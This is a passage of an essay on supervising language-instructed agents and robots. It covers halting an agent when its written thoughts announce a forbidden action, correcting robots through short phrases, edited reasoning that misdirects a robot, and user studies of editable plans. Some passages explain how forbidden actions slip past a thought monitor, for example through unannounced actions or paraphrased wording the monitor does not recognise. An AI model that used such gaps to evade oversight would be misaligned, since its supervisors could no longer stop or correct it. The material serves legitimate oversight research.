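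Another check could run before the robot moves. The system would compute the executor's next actions twice, once with the new instruction and once with a blank one, as Fang, Feng and colleagues do to strengthen the instruction's effect. If the two results are nearly identical in a scene that allows several tasks, the instruction is probably having no effect, and the planner could rephrase it or reset the arm. This check doesn't require testing the instruction beforehand, and on their robot the second calculation raised the delay only from 80 to 127 milliseconds. It can't detect cases where the instruction changes the executor's actions but the new actions are the wrong ones.

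## What a person can read from a plan and correct

A person reading an agent's plan may want to predict, stop or change its next action. A prediction will be right if the plan's words match the agent's behaviour. Stopping the agent also requires the words to appear early enough, and correcting it requires the executor to respond to the new words. Researchers measured some of this in two systems from 2023 and 2024, and later studies have tested what people do with the plans.

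### Stopping an agent because of what it wrote

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) trained an agent to write a short sentence at every time step and then act on it. They call these sentences thoughts, but each works as an instruction that the executor receives along with the task and the observations. The agent worked on the hardest level of the BabyAI grid world. Its training data came from a program that solves the tasks by fixed rules. Hu and Clune translated the program's internal state into sentences such as "open red door to explore". The data therefore contained no human thoughts, although the method's long-term aim is to imitate them. The agent solved 96.2% of new tasks, compared with 91.2% for one trained on actions alone.

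One test of agreement between words and behaviour checked whether the agent announced each action other than moving around, such as picking something up, before taking it. The score was nearly perfect, even on tasks much harder than those in training. The announcements probably also influence the actions. When the solver program supplied the thoughts instead, the agent succeeded at almost all of the hardest tasks, so the executor was using them.

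Hu and Clune then halted the agent whenever it generated a thought that described a forbidden action. They tried three bans: touching anything red, picking up any ball, and picking up the object the task required. They chose the bans after training and didn't change the network. In each case, halting removed almost all of the forbidden behaviour.

A forbidden action can get through because the agent didn't announce it or because the monitor didn't recognise the announcement. If d is the share of such actions announced in time, and f is the share of announcements that the monitor misses, then:

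P(action gets through) = (1 − d) + d · f

With d = 0.98 and f = 0.05 (invented numbers), about 7% get through. In this experiment f was probably close to zero, because the thoughts followed a few sentence patterns and a monitor could look for the word "ball". A planner with a wider vocabulary might write "grab the round thing", which is harder to catch. The result is better evidence for monitoring templates than for monitoring free text. It also counts forbidden actions but not needless halts.

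On a robot, the check has to be fast as well. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that a collision may happen while the system is still diagnosing the problem that leads to it. Looking up an instruction on a list takes almost no time, while judging a new sentence may require another call to a language model.

Reading the thoughts also helped Hu and Clune find a fault in how they had trained their agent. An early version kept writing "pickup blue box to complete putnext mission" from step 53 until time ran out at step 2,880. They realised that it had trained only with correct thoughts, so it had never practised recovering from a wrong one. Switching abruptly to the agent's own thoughts during training produced nonsense such as "pickup door door", but a gradual switch worked.

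### Correcting a robot in short phrases

*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) let people change a robot's instructions while it was moving. One network writes a phrase such as "move arm forward", then computes the movement from that phrase, the task and the camera image. A program wrote the training phrases by checking which way the arm had moved in each recording and naming the largest movements first. It built more than 2,500 phrases from a small set of parts. People had labelled the movements less reliably, partly because the camera angle misled them about direction.

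To correct the robot, the operator presses a key and types a different phrase, or uses a shortcut for a common one. The screen can show the robot's current phrase to help the operator decide. At regular intervals, the system prompts the operator to keep the correction, change it or return control to the robot.

The team tested eight difficult kitchen tasks, such as closing a jar of pistachios, with ten trials of each. RT-2 is an earlier model that computes movements directly from the task:

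| System | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| RT-2 | 25 |
| RT-2, trained further on remote-control corrections | 13 |
| RT-H | 40 |
| RT-H, trained further on corrected phrases | 63 |

When a person corrected the phrases live, RT-H succeeded nearly every time. The further training used 30 successful corrected episodes per task and taught the network only which phrase to write, since it could already carry the phrases out. Also training it on the movements from those episodes gave a smaller improvement, to about 49%.

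The rise from 40% to 63% is about three standard errors. The comparison with remote control is less certain, because the operators corrected a different model that made different mistakes, and there was only one round of corrections.

Corrections can also introduce errors. After further training on the corrections, the robot got worse at putting a packet of oatmeal in a bowl. It often grasped the packet and then kept writing "close gripper", probably because that phrase was too common in the corrections. Anyone reading the log could see where it was stuck. Typing corrections can also be slower than moving the arm by remote control if a command like "move arm left" carries the packet past the bowl.

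Short commands are still useful when a robot understands longer requests. In the user study in *SkillComposer* (2026), participants needed fewer prompts on all three tasks with a system that accepted high-level requests. But they did slightly better at the task of feeding someone with a system that needed very specific commands, because feeding often required small adjustments near the end.

### When the correction contradicts the request

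RT-H's executor receives the original task as well as the corrected phrase, so the two can conflict. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, measured the effect of such a conflict in DeepThinkVLA, a single network that writes out its reasoning before each short series of movements. They replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, on the ten LIBERO tasks that share one scene:

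| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3 |
| Correct | Names the wrong object | 76.5 |
| Names the wrong object | Correct | 59.3 |
| Names the wrong object | Based on the wrong instruction | 11.5 |

Correct reasoning recovered more than half of the success lost to a bad instruction, and it helped on all ten tasks, by 10 to 87 points. So text that a person could edit does affect what the robot does. But success was still 38 points below normal, a larger gap than the 5 to 15 points Trinh and colleagues had predicted. They also cite an earlier experiment in which the instruction was right and a person corrected only the robot's reasoning, and success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%.

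The second row shows that a person can't reliably predict what the robot will do from its reasoning alone. The reasoning named a different object from the one requested, yet the robot still did what it was asked in about three-quarters of those runs. The 20-point drop also points to a risk, since anyone who can edit the reasoning can misdirect the robot.

A designer can avoid the conflict by giving the executor less text. In *MotorMind* (2026), the planner can pass on only the wording of one step and a criterion for success. A correction to that wording then doesn't conflict with an older request, and a reader sees everything the planner sent the executor.

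### What people do with a plan they can edit

These experiments show what a good correction can achieve, but not whether ordinary users make good ones. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 35 people and a two-armed kitchen robot. A language model built each plan from nine listed actions, such as "grasp" and "pour", with details such as positions filled in. Participants used three versions of the system. One hid the plan, one showed its main steps, and one showed every step and let people edit the plan. All three let them try the plan in simulation first.

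People felt more in control with the editable plan than with the hidden one, and rated the robot as more transparent. Showing only the main steps made no significant difference to either rating. The editable plan also showed more detail, so the higher ratings could come from the editing, the extra detail or both. The editable plan took more work to use than the one with only the main steps, and people didn't complete more of the task with it. Some participants found it easier to enter a position than to describe one in words, which is an advantage of a listed action with slots.

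Editing can also make a plan worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a language-model agent for simulated errands such as booking flights and paying bills. The agent wrote its plans as ordinary sentences, and about half the participants could edit them. Editing improved a plan that had combined two actions in one step. But for the three plans that started with the top score of 5, editing lowered the average quality to between 4.3 and 4.8.

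People were also poor at spotting bad plans. On the three tasks with flawed plans, their trust matched the plan's quality at most 27% of the time, because many trusted plans that merely sounded plausible. Even with a top-scoring plan, 235 of 717 cases ended with the wrong result, nearly always because the agent got a detail wrong or failed to produce a valid action. These were software tasks, but a robot's user can't detect such errors by reading the plan either, because they happen afterwards.

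### Fixed phrases compared with free text

No published user study seems to compare how well people predict or correct an agent when its planner picks from a list and when it writes freely, with the same executor. The closest is *CoRI* (Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues, 2025), in which a robot simulated washing and shaving the arms of 16 people and brought them food. The robot either stayed silent, used a script ("I'm moving towards your…", followed by a body part), or spoke sentences that a language model had written from the planned movement. People felt more confident about predicting the robot when it spoke the model's sentences than when it used the script or stayed silent.

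The free sentences also contained more information than the script, which named only a body part. They could include speed, force and what the person should do. A longer script might have done as well. Wang and colleagues had the participants rate their own understanding but didn't test their predictions. The sentences described a movement the robot had already planned, so changing them would not have changed the robot's behaviour.

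Other evidence favours fixed wording. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) cites a user study in which people found a language model's explanations of a robot harder to understand and less trustworthy than ones made from templates.

The order in which people see a plan's steps can also affect how soon they understand it. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), people read a written list of a warehouse robot's steps and guessed its goal soonest when the most informative steps came first. With a second ordering, they needed to see half the plan to guess as well, and with a third, almost all of it. The robot had only three kinds of action, so order can make a plan easier or harder to follow even when it is built from a very small set of instructions.

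A fixed phrase can leave out differences that a sentence could state. Given "rotate arm right", RT-H may keep the arm raised above a closed jar or lower it towards a lid on the table. The agent in *Thought Cloning* states whether it is opening a door "to explore" or to complete its task, which suggests what it will do next. A list that used the single entry "open red door" for both cases would omit the agent's purpose.

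A freely written sentence can describe more than the robot will do. Robots train on much narrower language than people use, as *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) also notes, so if a planner writes "gently set the cracked bowl down, away from the edge", the executor may respond only to "set the bowl down". A reader would reasonably expect the robot to be careful, and couldn't tell from the sentence that it might not be. I think this is a more serious problem for someone supervising a robot than a listed phrase that covers two behaviours, because a developer who finds such a phrase can split it into two entries, but unsupported words like "gently" can turn up in any new sentence.

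### Auditing 500 instructions

Suppose a developer tests each of the 500 MiniRTS instructions 100 times in varied positions. At a minute each, the 50,000 trials would take about 35 days on one machine, or less than two days on 20.

The result is a record of what the executor does when given each instruction. In an invented example, the executor is told to "build a swordman" 100 times and builds a swordman 72 times, a spearman 21 times and nothing 7 times. The standard error on the 72% is about 4.5 percentage points. Someone who reads that instruction in a log then knows roughly how far to trust it, and can decide in advance whether to allow it.

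The dictionary would still omit many rare faults. If an instruction goes badly wrong in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in 100 trials is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If all 500 instructions had such a fault, the audit would miss it in about 183 of them.

Fifty thousand trials are much less informative for free text than for a fixed list. The human players in MiniRTS typed 50,669 different instructions, so 50,000 trials could test almost every instruction once, and a single trial is weak evidence of what an instruction usually does.

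The chance that the planner's next sentence will be new, and so untested, is roughly the share of sampled sentences that appeared exactly once. If 20,000 of the 50,000 sampled sentences appeared once, that chance is about 40%. The developer could have the agent ask for approval before acting on a new sentence, but at the human players' average of 14 instructions per game, someone would have to review about five or six sentences each game.
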